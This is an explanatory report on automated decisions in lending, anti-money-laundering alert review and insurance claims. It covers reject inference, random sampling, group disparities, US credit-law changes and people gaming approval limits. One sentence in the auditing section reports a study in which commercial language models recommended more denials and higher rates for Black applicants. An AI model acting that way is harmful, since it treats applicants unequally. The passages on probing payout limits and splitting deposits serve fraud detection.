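Most of the established methods made almost no difference, and labelling everyone as bad was much worse than doing nothing. The Heckman-type model had little to correct because Monedo automated all its approvals, so no underwriter acted on unrecorded information. In the researchers' simulations, the Heckman-type model beat their own method only when people overrode more than about 20% of the software's decisions.

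That method, bias-aware self-learning, is more selective about which refused applicants it uses. It excludes those least like past borrowers, because the model can't predict their outcomes reliably, and those most like past borrowers, because they add little new information. A simple model then labels only the applicants for whom its predictions are most certain, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until performance stops improving. It reduced bad loans by 1.8 percentage points, a worthwhile gain, but the researchers were testing their own method and used only one lender's data.

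Kozodoi and colleagues found more value in correcting a model's evaluation than in correcting its training. Their evaluation method adds refused applicants to the test data and gives each one a random outcome, based on the probability of default from an old score. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The typical error in predicting the area under the curve fell from 0.123 to 0.011. More accurate forecasts let a lender choose a better acceptance rate. They estimate that this would be worth $29.27 on an average loan of $375, compared with $2.97 for the better training method. The first figure is 7.8% of the loan and may be too high, because they elsewhere put the maximum gain at 5.7%. Even 5.7% would be several times the gain from training.

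This kind of evaluation still assumes the old score is roughly right about people the lender refused. In the study's simulations, using even a poor score was better than leaving those people out, but a lender can't tell from its own records how poor its score is.

More recent work hasn't settled whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* tests another selective labelling method on a large real dataset and finds a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a new measure designed for refused applicants. Bücker reports that Scarone and Baeza-Yates found in 2026 that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model, reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall, the share of defaulters it identifies, collapses. If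 few borrowers in the test data default, a model can miss most of them and still look accurate.

Reject inference will therefore probably help little if a lender accepts most applicants, and a reported improvement is not reliable if it was tested only on accepted borrowers.

### Approving a few refused applicants at random

Monedo's 1,967 random approvals made it possible to compare the methods. They also showed how risky its applicants were, since 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of its normal loans. Even if every refused applicant in the researchers' file had gone bad, the file's overall rate would have been only 58%. The file probably leaves out many refusals, because it contains more than twice as many accepted applicants as refused ones, while Monedo historically accepted only 20–40% of applicants. No method of filling in missing outcomes could have identified applicants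 who weren't in the file.

Random approval needs no assumption about why the lender refused people, but it costs money. In the earlier example, a default costs $4,000 and a good loan earns $400. Of the 100 applicants whom software refused automatically, 40 would have defaulted, so approving one of them at random costs an average of $1,360. With 200 such loans, the lender could estimate the default rate to within about seven percentage points, at a cost of $272,000.

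The lender can get more useful information for less money by concentrating on applicants just beyond the refusal threshold. Suppose it refuses 5,000 people a year whose risk of default its model estimates at 18%. Approving 200 of them at random costs about $78,000 if the model is right. But if their true risk is 6%, each loan earns $136 on average, and the lender has been giving up $680,000 a year by refusing them all. About 36 of the 200 would default if the risk is 18% and about 12 if it is 6%, so 200 loans are enough to tell the two apart.

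The lender should still approve a few applicants far from the threshold whom it would otherwise refuse, because a model can be badly wrong about a whole group of people. When it combines the results, it has to weight each loan by the number of refused applicants it represents. If it approves one in 25 near the threshold and one in 500 elsewhere, each loan near the threshold counts for 25 applicants and each of the others counts for 500.

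Underwriters must not be able to veto the random approvals on their own judgement, or the sample will again contain only people who look safe. The lender should, however, exclude applicants who clearly can't afford the loan before it draws the sample, since a default harms the borrower too. The results will apply only to the remaining applicants. Smaller loans limit the damage, but people may repay $500 more reliably than $10,000. Random approval is much easier to justify for small consumer loans than for mortgages.

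### Sampling closed alerts and paid claims

A bank learns whether a closed alert was reportable only if someone investigates it. Suppose software closes 100,000 alerts a year, and analysts review a random sample of 300 and find none that were reportable. If 1% of all the closed alerts were reportable, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the reportable share is therefore about 1%, so the bank could still have missed as many as 1,000 reportable alerts.

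When a sample contains no bad cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%, or 100 missed alerts if the software closed 100,000. An analyst who clears 20 alerts a day would need 150 working days to review that sample. The limit as a percentage barely depends on how many alerts the software closed, so a small bank needs almost as large a sample as a big one for the same assurance.

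To show that fewer than 0.2% of its closed alerts were reportable, a bank that reviews a sample of 1,500 must find none. But even if the true rate is 0.1%, well within the target, the sample has a 78% chance of containing at least one reportable alert, and a single one raises the upper limit to about 0.3%. The bank should plan a larger sample that leaves room for a few reportable alerts.

Much smaller samples can show that a threshold is badly wrong. If analysts review 20 alerts from just below it and eight are reportable, the true rate there is very likely between 19% and 64%, so the bank can act without another 3,000 reviews.

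### Reviewing more cases near the threshold

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on cases that are almost certainly harmless. In stratified sampling, the bank divides the closed alerts into groups by score and reviews a larger share of the alerts in the riskier groups. For example, if 5,000 of the 100,000 closed alerts scored just below the threshold, the bank would review a larger share of those 5,000 than of the other 95,000.

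| Score | Closed alerts | Reviewed | Reportable | Estimated total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Lower | 95,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 48 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 41 | 248 |

The bank estimates the number missed in each group and then adds the results. If it applied the overall rate of 41 in 3,000 to all 100,000 alerts, it would estimate that almost 1,400 were missed. At these rates, the estimate of 248 has a margin of error of about 110, compared with about 180 for a simple random sample of the same size. The bank also learns that 4% of alerts just below the threshold are reportable, which it needs to know to decide whether to lower the threshold.

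Reviewing only the alerts near the threshold would be a mistake, because the scores may be wrong for a whole type of activity, such as the car-wash deposits in the earlier example. The one reportable alert among the 2,000 low-scoring ones is worth examining closely, because it alone is compatible with as many as 225 missed alerts in that group, and it may show which kind of case the software scores wrongly.

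An insurer can use the same plan for the claims it pays automatically, grouping them by claim amount as well as fraud score. It should choose the sample when the claims arrive and pay them as usual, so that honest customers don't wait. An investigator can then ask for the repair invoice or inspect the car while the evidence still exists.

### Hiding the score from reviewers

An analyst who knows that an alert scored 3 out of 100 will expect it to be harmless and may stop looking sooner. Her review then partly repeats the software's assessment. The bank should hide the score and mix the sampled alerts into her ordinary work, so that she can't tell which ones the software had marked for closure. Mixing also avoids the errors that can occur when nearly all the alerts in a queue are of one kind.

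The upper limits above assume that reviewers recognise every bad case. If they catch only 60%, finding no bad cases in a sample of 300 gives an upper limit of 1.7% rather than 1%. The bank can estimate the share that reviewers catch by adding old cases it knows to be reportable to the sample, with the outcome removed. Reviewers' mistakes and missing outcomes can also distort measures of fairness when a firm compares groups of customers (see the section on checking who is referred).

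### Reporting duties

A bank lacks outcomes for the alerts that software closes, so it should review a random sample of them. It does not need to copy the lender's experiment exactly, which would mean closing some suspicious alerts at random and might lead it to knowingly fail to report crime. To learn whether software could safely close more alerts, the bank can record what the software would have done while analysts continue to review every alert.

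The sample will sometimes uncover activity that the bank must report, and may show that similar activity went unreported for years. Some managers will see this as a reason not to test. U.S. Bank, which agreed to pay $613 million, shows the risk of testing without acting on the results. In December 2009, its anti-money-laundering officer, whose staff was already “stretched dangerously thin”, warned in a memo that a regulator “could very easily argue” that the results called for more investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against US Bancorp*.

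The bank kept its limits on alerts. In a court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice says the bank employed only 32 money-laundering investigators even when it had more than $340 billion in assets. A later analysis found that the bank had failed to file thousands of reports on time. A bank should therefore set aside enough analysts to handle the extra alerts from a lower threshold before it draws a sample.

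## Checking who is referred and whether groups are treated unequally

Reviewing a random sample of closed cases shows a firm how many mistakes its software makes, but to see which customers they affect, the firm has to break its figures down by race, sex, age or any other characteristic that concerns it. Approval rates are the obvious place to start, but they don't reflect delays or requests for documents. An applicant approved for a loan after a week and three requests for payslips counts the same as one approved in a minute.

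### Equal approvals, unequal referrals

A lender should compare how often it approves applicants from each group, how often it refers them to underwriters, what the underwriters decide, and how much delay and paperwork the applicants face. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the end | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Referred to an underwriter | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
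| Approved after referral | 100 of 200 (50%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Asked for extra documents after referral | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Average wait after referral | 3 days | 5 days |

Both groups were approved at the same rate, but 24% of all applicants in group B had to find extra documents, compared with 8% in group A. Among approved applicants, 37.5% in group B had to wait for an underwriter, compared with 12.5% in group A. Some applicants give up while they wait, so a lender that leaves withdrawn applications out of its figures will miss part of the harm.

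The underwriters approved more of the referrals from group B. The software may refer too many sound applicants from that group, or the underwriters may hold its applicants to a lower standard. The approval figures alone can't show which.

The final outcome is even less informative for insurance claims, because insurers eventually pay most of them. An insurer could pay 98% of claims from each group and still send 5% of one group's claims and 15% of the other's to fraud investigators. The most useful comparison for fraud flags is the share of harmless customers flagged in each group.

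### Mortgage lenders and their software

US mortgage lenders must report applicants' race to the government. Since 2018, most have also had to report credit scores and the underwriting software's recommendation. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of these data for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through Desktop Underwriter, Loan Product Advisor or a similar government system. None of these systems may use race or neighbourhood.

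The software withheld a favourable recommendation from 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows how many percentage points higher the lenders' denial rate was for each group than for white applicants, as the researchers took more facts into account.

| Facts taken into account | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
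|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also credit score, debts, income, loan size, location and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, so the last row suggests a large improvement. Bhutta and colleagues kept their estimate of 1 to 2 points in their 2025 published version.

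The remaining gap appears whether or not the software recommended acceptance. Lenders denied about 7% of the applicants it recommended accepting, and Black applicants in this group were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than comparable white applicants. Lenders denied about 60% of the other applicants, and the gap was 3 percentage points. Lenders were therefore far from treating every unfavourable recommendation as a refusal, although some of these loans had only broken an eligibility rule.

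Bhutta and colleagues argue that discrimination accounts for less than the full 1 to 2 points. Lenders also consider facts missing from the data, such as cash reserves, and some set stricter standards for them than the software does. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points at the strictest third of large lenders and 0.7 at the least strict third. Stricter lenders' loans also had fewer serious delinquencies, which suggests that their standards reduced risk. This is reasonable evidence that the missing facts matter, but it doesn't rule out bias, because a lender that turns down more people on its own judgement also has more opportunities to treat groups differently.

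The differences in delay were larger. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, 21% had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to have had to do so than similar white borrowers. They were also 4.5 points more likely to have had their closing date postponed. The survey left out people whose applications failed, some possibly because of such delays. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or trouble verifying information, so poorer service may be causing some referred applications to be denied.

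### When software replaces discretion

Pandemic loans provide a clearer test of what happens when people have less say. From 2020, the US government distributed more than $800 billion to small businesses through private lenders under the Paycheck Protection Program. The government guaranteed the loans in full and set their size by a formula, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. But many had far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first.

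*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied some smaller banks that automated their processing during the programme. Before the change, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but 4.3 points remained after the researchers accounted for loan size, location and other firm characteristics.

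The study also used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace, Lendio, had sent to lenders almost at random. Applicants couldn't choose the lender, so differences in where people apply cannot explain the results. At online lenders with highly automated systems, Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get a loan. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points, or about 12%, less likely. If Lendio sent their application to a conventional lender, they were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan from the programme.

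One of the researchers worked for a company that digitizes documents for lenders, but the random routing makes the result hard to dismiss. The result applies to software that handles forms and checks payrolls, not to software that predicts default. In this case, automation removed decisions in which staff could be biased, without adding a risk score that might produce its own gaps between groups.

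The evidence on mortgage prices is less favourable to automation. In the 2019 working paper *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared interest rates on loans whose default risk Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already priced. Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $200,000 purchase loan, that is about $158 a year. According to NBER's summary of the work, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference in rejections.

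Bhutta and colleagues object that the rejection estimates in a later version don't account for credit scores. In their own data, which do account for scores, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at online lenders than at others. The two studies cover different years, and online mortgage lenders still employ people to verify documents, so neither result establishes whether the online lenders' software is fairer. Bhutta and colleagues found smaller price differences for 2018 and 2019: 0.01 points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, plus slightly higher upfront fees. A lender should compare rates and fees together, because borrowers can pay more upfront to get a lower rate.

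### Thin files and better models

Software that treats identical files identically may still predict risk less accurately for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds. They estimated how risky rejected mortgage applicants were from whether those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants, as measured by the area under the curve.

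Blattner and Nelson then built separate models for each group, but this barely reduced the gap in accuracy. The problem was mostly in the credit records. Differences such as few past loans or a short credit history ("thin files") explained roughly half of the gap. They estimate that making scores equally precise across groups could cut differences in approval rates by up to half. That estimate comes from a simulated mortgage market, so it indicates how important the problem is but doesn't predict the effect of any particular reform.

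Sparse data can lead to referral because a score based on little information stays close to the average. Suppose the earlier lender, which refers applicants whose risk of default is between 3.3% and 16.3%, receives applications from two groups that each have an average risk of 10%. Group A's long histories allow the score to separate the 60% of members with a 2% risk, whom the lender approves automatically, from the 40% with a 22% risk, whom it refuses. Group B's files are so thin that everyone scores 10%, and the lender refers the whole group. If the average risk were 20%, the lender would automatically refuse everyone in group B, including people who would have repaid.

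Referral helps these applicants only if the underwriter can learn something the file lacks, such as whether they pay their rent on time. Lenders can also gather the missing data through experimental approvals like those described earlier, as Blattner suggests in a Stanford GSB article.

Better prediction from the same data doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson cite research by Andreas Fuster and colleagues as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups. Bhutta and colleagues cite the 2022 version of that research, *Predictably Unequal?*, as finding that more sophisticated models could slightly reduce differences in denials. An invented example shows how a more accurate model can have either effect on approvals while widening the gap.

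Suppose a lender without underwriters approves anyone whose risk is below 9.1%. Its old model assigns an 8% risk to everyone in two equally large groups, so it approves them all. A better model, which doesn't use group membership, finds that 80% of group A and 40% of group B have a 4% risk, and that everyone else has a 14% risk. The lender now approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. With a 7% threshold, it would have refused everyone under the old model, and the better model would have created the same 40-point gap while raising approvals in both groups. An auditor who looks only at the gap can't tell whether the better model raised or lowered approvals.

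### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor first needs to know which group each customer belongs to. If the firm doesn't record race, the auditor may have to estimate it. Howell and colleagues predicted business owners' race from their names and locations, then confirmed that the results held for owners who had stated their race. Such estimates misclassify some people, which usually makes a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

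If software refers groups unequally, the cause must be the scores, the thresholds or the hard rules, so the firm should record what triggered each referral. Suppose a rule refers everyone who has moved house in the past year, and it causes most of the extra referrals in group B. If underwriters approve nearly all of these people and few of them default, the lender can drop the rule without losing much money.

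The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes such an experiment at Lehigh University, in which commercial language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Those models are now out of date, but the method works on any software. Passing the test shows only that the software doesn't react to race itself, and it could still react to a postcode or type of job that is more common in one group.

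The auditor should compare across groups how often underwriters refuse applicants the software favoured and approve those it didn't, as Bhutta and colleagues did. Detecting a difference between denial rates of 8% and 10% would usually require about 3,200 comparable applicants in each group, so a small lender may miss bias among its underwriters. A lender could also hide names and addresses from underwriters for a random half of the referrals and see whether the gap between groups narrows, though this is difficult if underwriters have to read payslips or phone the applicant.

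Adjusting for applicants' finances can hide unequal treatment. If staff give one group less help in documenting its income, its members will look more indebted than they are, and the adjusted figures will seem to justify refusing them. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this by comparing the incomes borrowers gave in a survey with those lenders recorded. They found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes more often, although the survey again covered only people who got a loan. An auditor should report the gap both before and after each adjustment.

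### What default rates can and can't show

If a lender holds group B to a higher standard than group A, the borrowers it only just approves in group B should default less often than those it only just approves in group A. However, comparing the average default rates of all borrowers in each group can give the wrong answer about whether the lender is biased.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. In group A, 90% of the borrowers have a risk of 2% and the rest have a risk of 9%, so 2.7% default. In group B, 20% have a risk of 2% and 80% have a risk of 9%, so 7.6% default. The lender appears to be lenient towards group B, although it applies the same standard to everyone. Even if it refused some group B applicants whom it would have accepted from group A, group B's default rate could still be higher.

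The right comparison is between borrowers at the margin of approval, but a lender's files rarely identify them when people make the decisions. Blattner and Nelson found some by looking at the months before government examinations of banks' service to local communities, when banks lend more and approve people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. A lender can find such borrowers in its own records if it has moved its approval threshold or randomly approved some applicants it would otherwise have refused.

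Even at the margin, a difference in defaults isn't the same as a difference in profit. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the government bears much of the credit risk on US mortgages and that some groups repay early more often than others. The test is also designed to detect prejudice that costs the lender money, so a lender that used race as an accurate predictor of default could pass it while breaking the law.

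### Unintended effects under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a federal law against discrimination in lending, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. For almost 50 years, Regulation B supported an "effects test". Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that this test prohibited neutral practices that disproportionately harmed protected groups (disparate impact). A lender could defend such a practice as a business necessity, for example if it reduced defaults.

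In April 2026, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed this, effective July 21. The regulation now states that ECOA “does not provide that the ‘effects test’ applies”, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Lenders still cannot legally treat people differently because of their race, or intentionally disadvantage them by using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. A lender that refers everyone with less than two years of credit history would break the new rule if it chose that criterion to keep out a particular ethnic group, but not if the group's extra referrals were unintended.

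Venable reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes the change, traces it to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

Courts have not yet decided whether the CFPB has read the statute correctly. Two advocacy groups and two companies that provide lenders with discrimination testing or related analysis sued in May 2026. They argue that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, a phrase the Supreme Court has read in employment law as covering effects. The CFPB replies that the statute contains no language covering effects and that the old test rested on legislative history. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the last brief isn't due until January 12,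 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29.

For now, federal credit regulation doesn't treat unintended disparate effects as discrimination under ECOA, but other laws may still cover them. Regulation B doesn't govern the Fair Housing Act, which separately covers mortgages. Leung (2026), a compliance blog post, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose laws still recognise disparate impact. A lender should check the law of each state where it operates before it stops testing. If the courts restore the effects test, a lender that stopped testing in July 2026 will have no record of how its thresholds affected different groups after that.

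## Guarding against people who learn the approval limits

An auditor can learn how a lender's software works by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one detail, and a fraudster can use the same method to find out which claims nobody checks. Suppose customers know only that an insurer automatically pays claims up to some limit below €2,000. (Examples in this section without a cited source are invented.) If a €1,000 claim goes to an adjuster, the limit is probably lower, and if the insurer pays a €400 claim within seconds, the limit is at least that high. Each claim can halve the remaining range, so five could narrow it to about €60. Customers who compare their experiences online can do this without anyone lying or making more than one claim.

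Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, warn that keeping a rule secret is not a robust defence, because information about it may leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from the decisions.

### Signs of gaming and their innocent explanations

The table lists some patterns a firm might see once people know or suspect where its limits are. Each has a possible innocent explanation, so a match is a reason to review the case, not to refuse it.

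| Pattern | What the firm can look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated applications with changed details | The same phone or bank account with a different income each time | The applicant corrected a mistake or asked for a smaller loan |
| Claims just below the payment limit | More claims in that range than in the ranges around it | A popular product costs slightly less than the limit |
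| Cash deposits split below a reporting amount | Deposits over several days that add up to more than that amount | A shop pays in its takings every evening |
| Invented identities | Many applicants who share an address or phone number and have very new credit files | Students share a house, or a family has recently moved to the country |
| Altered damage photos | The same car or dent in an earlier claim | The customer cropped or brightened a genuine picture |

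### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage through methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Fraud, by contrast, involves lying, such as inventing an income.

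A person can also respond to a rule by becoming a better applicant. If she pays off a credit card to raise her score and can then afford her new loan more easily, the lender should be pleased. Often an action is partly gaming and partly real improvement. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a bigger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. People who saved for that reason were trying to influence the lender's decision, but they did build up real savings.

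A lender can use later defaults to tell whether borrowers really reduced their debt or just moved it. Suppose people with low card balances default 3% of the time and people with high balances 9% of the time. If borrowers who cut their balances just before applying default at a rate near 3%, the improvement was probably real. If the rate is near 9%, they probably moved the debt somewhere the lender couldn't see, and the lender should give the balance less weight.

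### How a stricter threshold burdens honest applicants

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-move game. The firm publishes its rule, and each applicant then changes what the rule measures if acceptance is worth more to her than the money or effort the change takes. The firm wants to accept the applicants who deserved it before anyone changed anything.

For example, a lender wants to accept everyone who scores 60 or more. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs $20 but makes nobody more likely to repay. If the lender sets its threshold at 60, everyone who scores between 51 and 59 will pay to reach it. The lender can stop them by raising the threshold to 69, because an applicant who scores 59 would then have to spend $200 to gain $200. The lender then accepts exactly the people it wanted, but those who score between 60 and 68 have to spend between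 $20 and $180 to get a loan.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the average cost to deserving applicants of getting approved. They prove, under fairly broad assumptions, that when a firm changes its threshold to make more accurate decisions despite gaming, it also increases the social burden. They also examined 301,536 US credit scores. Among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so they would need to gain more points to meet a higher threshold. The gap in burden between the groups widened as the threshold rose. The scores were real, but the cost of raising a score was assumed, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

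Milli and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two thresholds. With a threshold of 64, the lender in the example would still accept some people who had gamed their way up from scores between 55 and 59, but deserving applicants would spend at most $80. The model assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly, which Milli and colleagues consider unlikely. They suggest that a firm might raise its threshold gradually as people learn the rule, instead of making every applicant bear the expense of guarding against gaming that hasn't started yet.

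### Choosing measures that are hard to fake

A lender can avoid some of this burden by relying less on things that people can easily change. Björkegren and colleagues tested the idea on 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app modelled on those that lenders use to set credit limits from customers' phone use. They first paid participants to change single habits, and found that people could send extra texts much more easily than they could make extra calls. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings a week to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Only some participants saw the formula. The standard formula used whatever habits predicted best, and a second gave less weight to habits that were easy to change.

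When the standard formula was secret, its typical error, measured in dollars of reward, was $4.00. When participants could see it, the error rose 23% to $4.93. The second formula's error was $4.31 when participants could see it, about 8% more than the secret standard formula's. A firm that says openness would ruin its model may therefore be using the wrong model. However, a fraud ring with months to study a real lender could do more damage than the participants, who had a week to respond and weren't borrowing money. The 12 phone habits in the main analysis also explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

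Björkegren and colleagues also estimate that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th. A rule that people can game therefore favours those who are good at gaming, who may not be the most likely to repay.

### Counting claims just below a limit

Suppose an insurer automatically pays claims of up to €500 and sorts a year's claims into €50 bands. The neighbouring bands hold about 200 claims each, but the one just below the limit holds 320. Chance is a poor explanation for the extra 120 claims, because a band that normally holds 200 would rarely hold more than about 230.

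The insurer has 120 extra claims to investigate, but it doesn't know which of the 320 they are. If it denied all 320, it would refuse about 200 claims that it would have received anyway. Even the extra claims may be honest. A popular phone may cost €499, or a garage may round its price down to spare customers a wait. A customer with €520 of damage may claim €495 to get her money today, and the insurer then pays less than if she had claimed the full amount.

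The other bands can help show where the extra claims came from. If the band just above the limit held only 80 claims, customers had probably trimmed larger claims or split them in two. If the bands below were unusually empty, customers had probably inflated smaller claims. In this example the neighbouring bands look normal, so the extra claims may be invented or may come from a wide range of other amounts.

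Moving the limit is a better test. If the insurer lowers it to €450, a bulge caused by the price of a phone will stay at €499, but one caused by the limit should move to just below €450 once people learn of the change. Investigators can also look for what the 320 claims have in common. If one garage submitted 70 of them but only about five in each neighbouring band, they should start with that garage.

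A bank can run the same test on cash deposits just below $10,000. The test would miss a customer who split $27,000 into five deposits of $5,400, so the bank also has to add up each customer's deposits over several days.

### What recent fraud figures measure

LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’* reports figures from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), whose members detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025. Exaggerated loss was the most common kind, with 26,900 cases. The average of £14,300 suggests most of this money was in claims too large for automatic payment. Small frauds may be rarer, or insurers may find fewer of them because nobody checks for them.

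The ABI figures don't count altered photos, and the evidence on those comes mostly from individual companies. According to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*, Zurich UK and the analytics firm Quantexa found AI-made evidence in one in five fake claims. That figure is a share of detected fakes, not of all claims, and the article doesn't include the counting method. Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* has examples from the insurer Admiral, including a photo of a damaged car edited to show a different number plate so that someone could claim twice. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 71%. It links the rise to exaggerated claims, though better detection could also have contributed.

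In Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), 36% of US consumers surveyed said they would consider digitally altering a claim image or document. People who would consider doing this often don't do it, and Verisk has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells anti-fraud services.

British insurers also detected 24% more cases of application fraud in 2025, according to Professional Security's *Fraud round-up*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that Cifas, which runs a shared UK fraud database, received more than 220,000 cases from its members in the first half of 2026. Nearly 130,000 involved identity fraud, up 9%, but those filed as "false identity" fell by 35%. The fall could reflect missed cases rather than less fraud. When a thief borrows in a real person's name, the victim eventually complains about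 the debt. No one complains if the borrower is invented, so the lender may record the unpaid loan as an ordinary default.

### Software that looks for fake photos

Some insurers use software to look for signs that an image is synthetic or altered. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* (2026) describes a system that examines the image and any text in it, then calculates a risk score that can lead to automatic approval, human review or rejection. SAS sells the system and gives no error rates for it.

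Error rates matter here because most claims are honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims include a fake photo, and the software flags 90 of these along with 5% of the honest claims. It flags 585 claims, of which 495 are honest. An insurer that rejected them all automatically would wrong more than five honest customers for every fraud it stopped. It should instead send flagged claims to an adjuster, who can ask for another picture or inspect the car.

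A detector can also correctly identify an edit that isn't fraudulent. *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) proposes using such software to find spliced claim photos, but also minor changes to colour, cropping and contrast, which many phones make when their owner taps a button. In *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked* (O’Hanlon, 2026), an investigations director raises the related worry that insurers are dismissing genuine footage as AI. Before relying on a detector, an insurer should test it on photos from claims the insurer has inspected in person, and report separately how many fakes the detector misses and how many genuine pictures it flags.

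### Random referral and varied limits

With random referral, nobody can be sure that a small claim will escape review. Suppose the insurer sends 5% of claims under €500 to adjusters, who catch 60% of the false ones. A false claim for €480 then has a 3% chance of detection. If the only penalty is losing the payment, the average gain falls from €480 to about €466, which will deter almost nobody. The fraudster would lose money on average only if the penalty were more than about €15,500. But someone who makes 20 such claims has a 46% chance of getting caught at least once, so random referral works better against repeat offenders than against a customer who exaggerates once.

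If the insurer receives 10,000 small claims a year, it has to pay for 500 reviews and delay 500 customers, nearly all of them honest. It can also use these reviews to estimate how many bad claims it misses.

Random referral doesn't hide the limit, because an instant payment shows that the limit is higher than the claim. Varying the limit makes it harder to find. If software picks a limit at random between €400 and €600 for each claim, a €480 claim has a 60% chance of instant payment. People can still learn that claims under €400 go straight through, so the insurer needs to refer some of those at random.

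To deter gaming, an insurer should randomise which claims to review rather than which to refuse. Two customers with identical claims may then wait different lengths of time. The insurer can honestly tell a customer that it chose her claim for a random check, but it would struggle to justify a random refusal.

### Delays, links and checks after payment

Delaying answers slows down anyone searching for a limit. Someone can run five test claims in minutes if answers are instant, but needs most of a week if each answer takes a day. The delay also gives the insurer time to notice that several customers have sent the same photo. But delaying every answer removes the main benefit of automation for everyone else and barely inconveniences a patient fraudster. A lender could answer first applications instantly and delay only the answer to a third attempt in a week, which would affect few honest people.

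Links between applications are often stronger evidence than a single file. Software that recognises the same dented door in two claims can catch the number-plate trick without proving that either picture is fake. Zurich combines its claims with company records, credit-bureau data and a shared register of insurance fraud. According to TechRadar, advanced analytics and AI identified £17.9 million of the £109.3 million of false claims that the company found, and other methods found the rest. Links can also harm innocent people, such as a tenant whose address a fraudster used before she moved in. An analyst should be able to see which detail connects the files, and the customer should have a chance to explain it.

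The insurer could also pay the 320 claims in the suspicious band immediately and check some of them afterwards, as it would with a random sample. This works when the customer has a policy to keep and an address the insurer has confirmed. It works badly for loans taken out under invented identities, because the borrower will have disappeared with the money.

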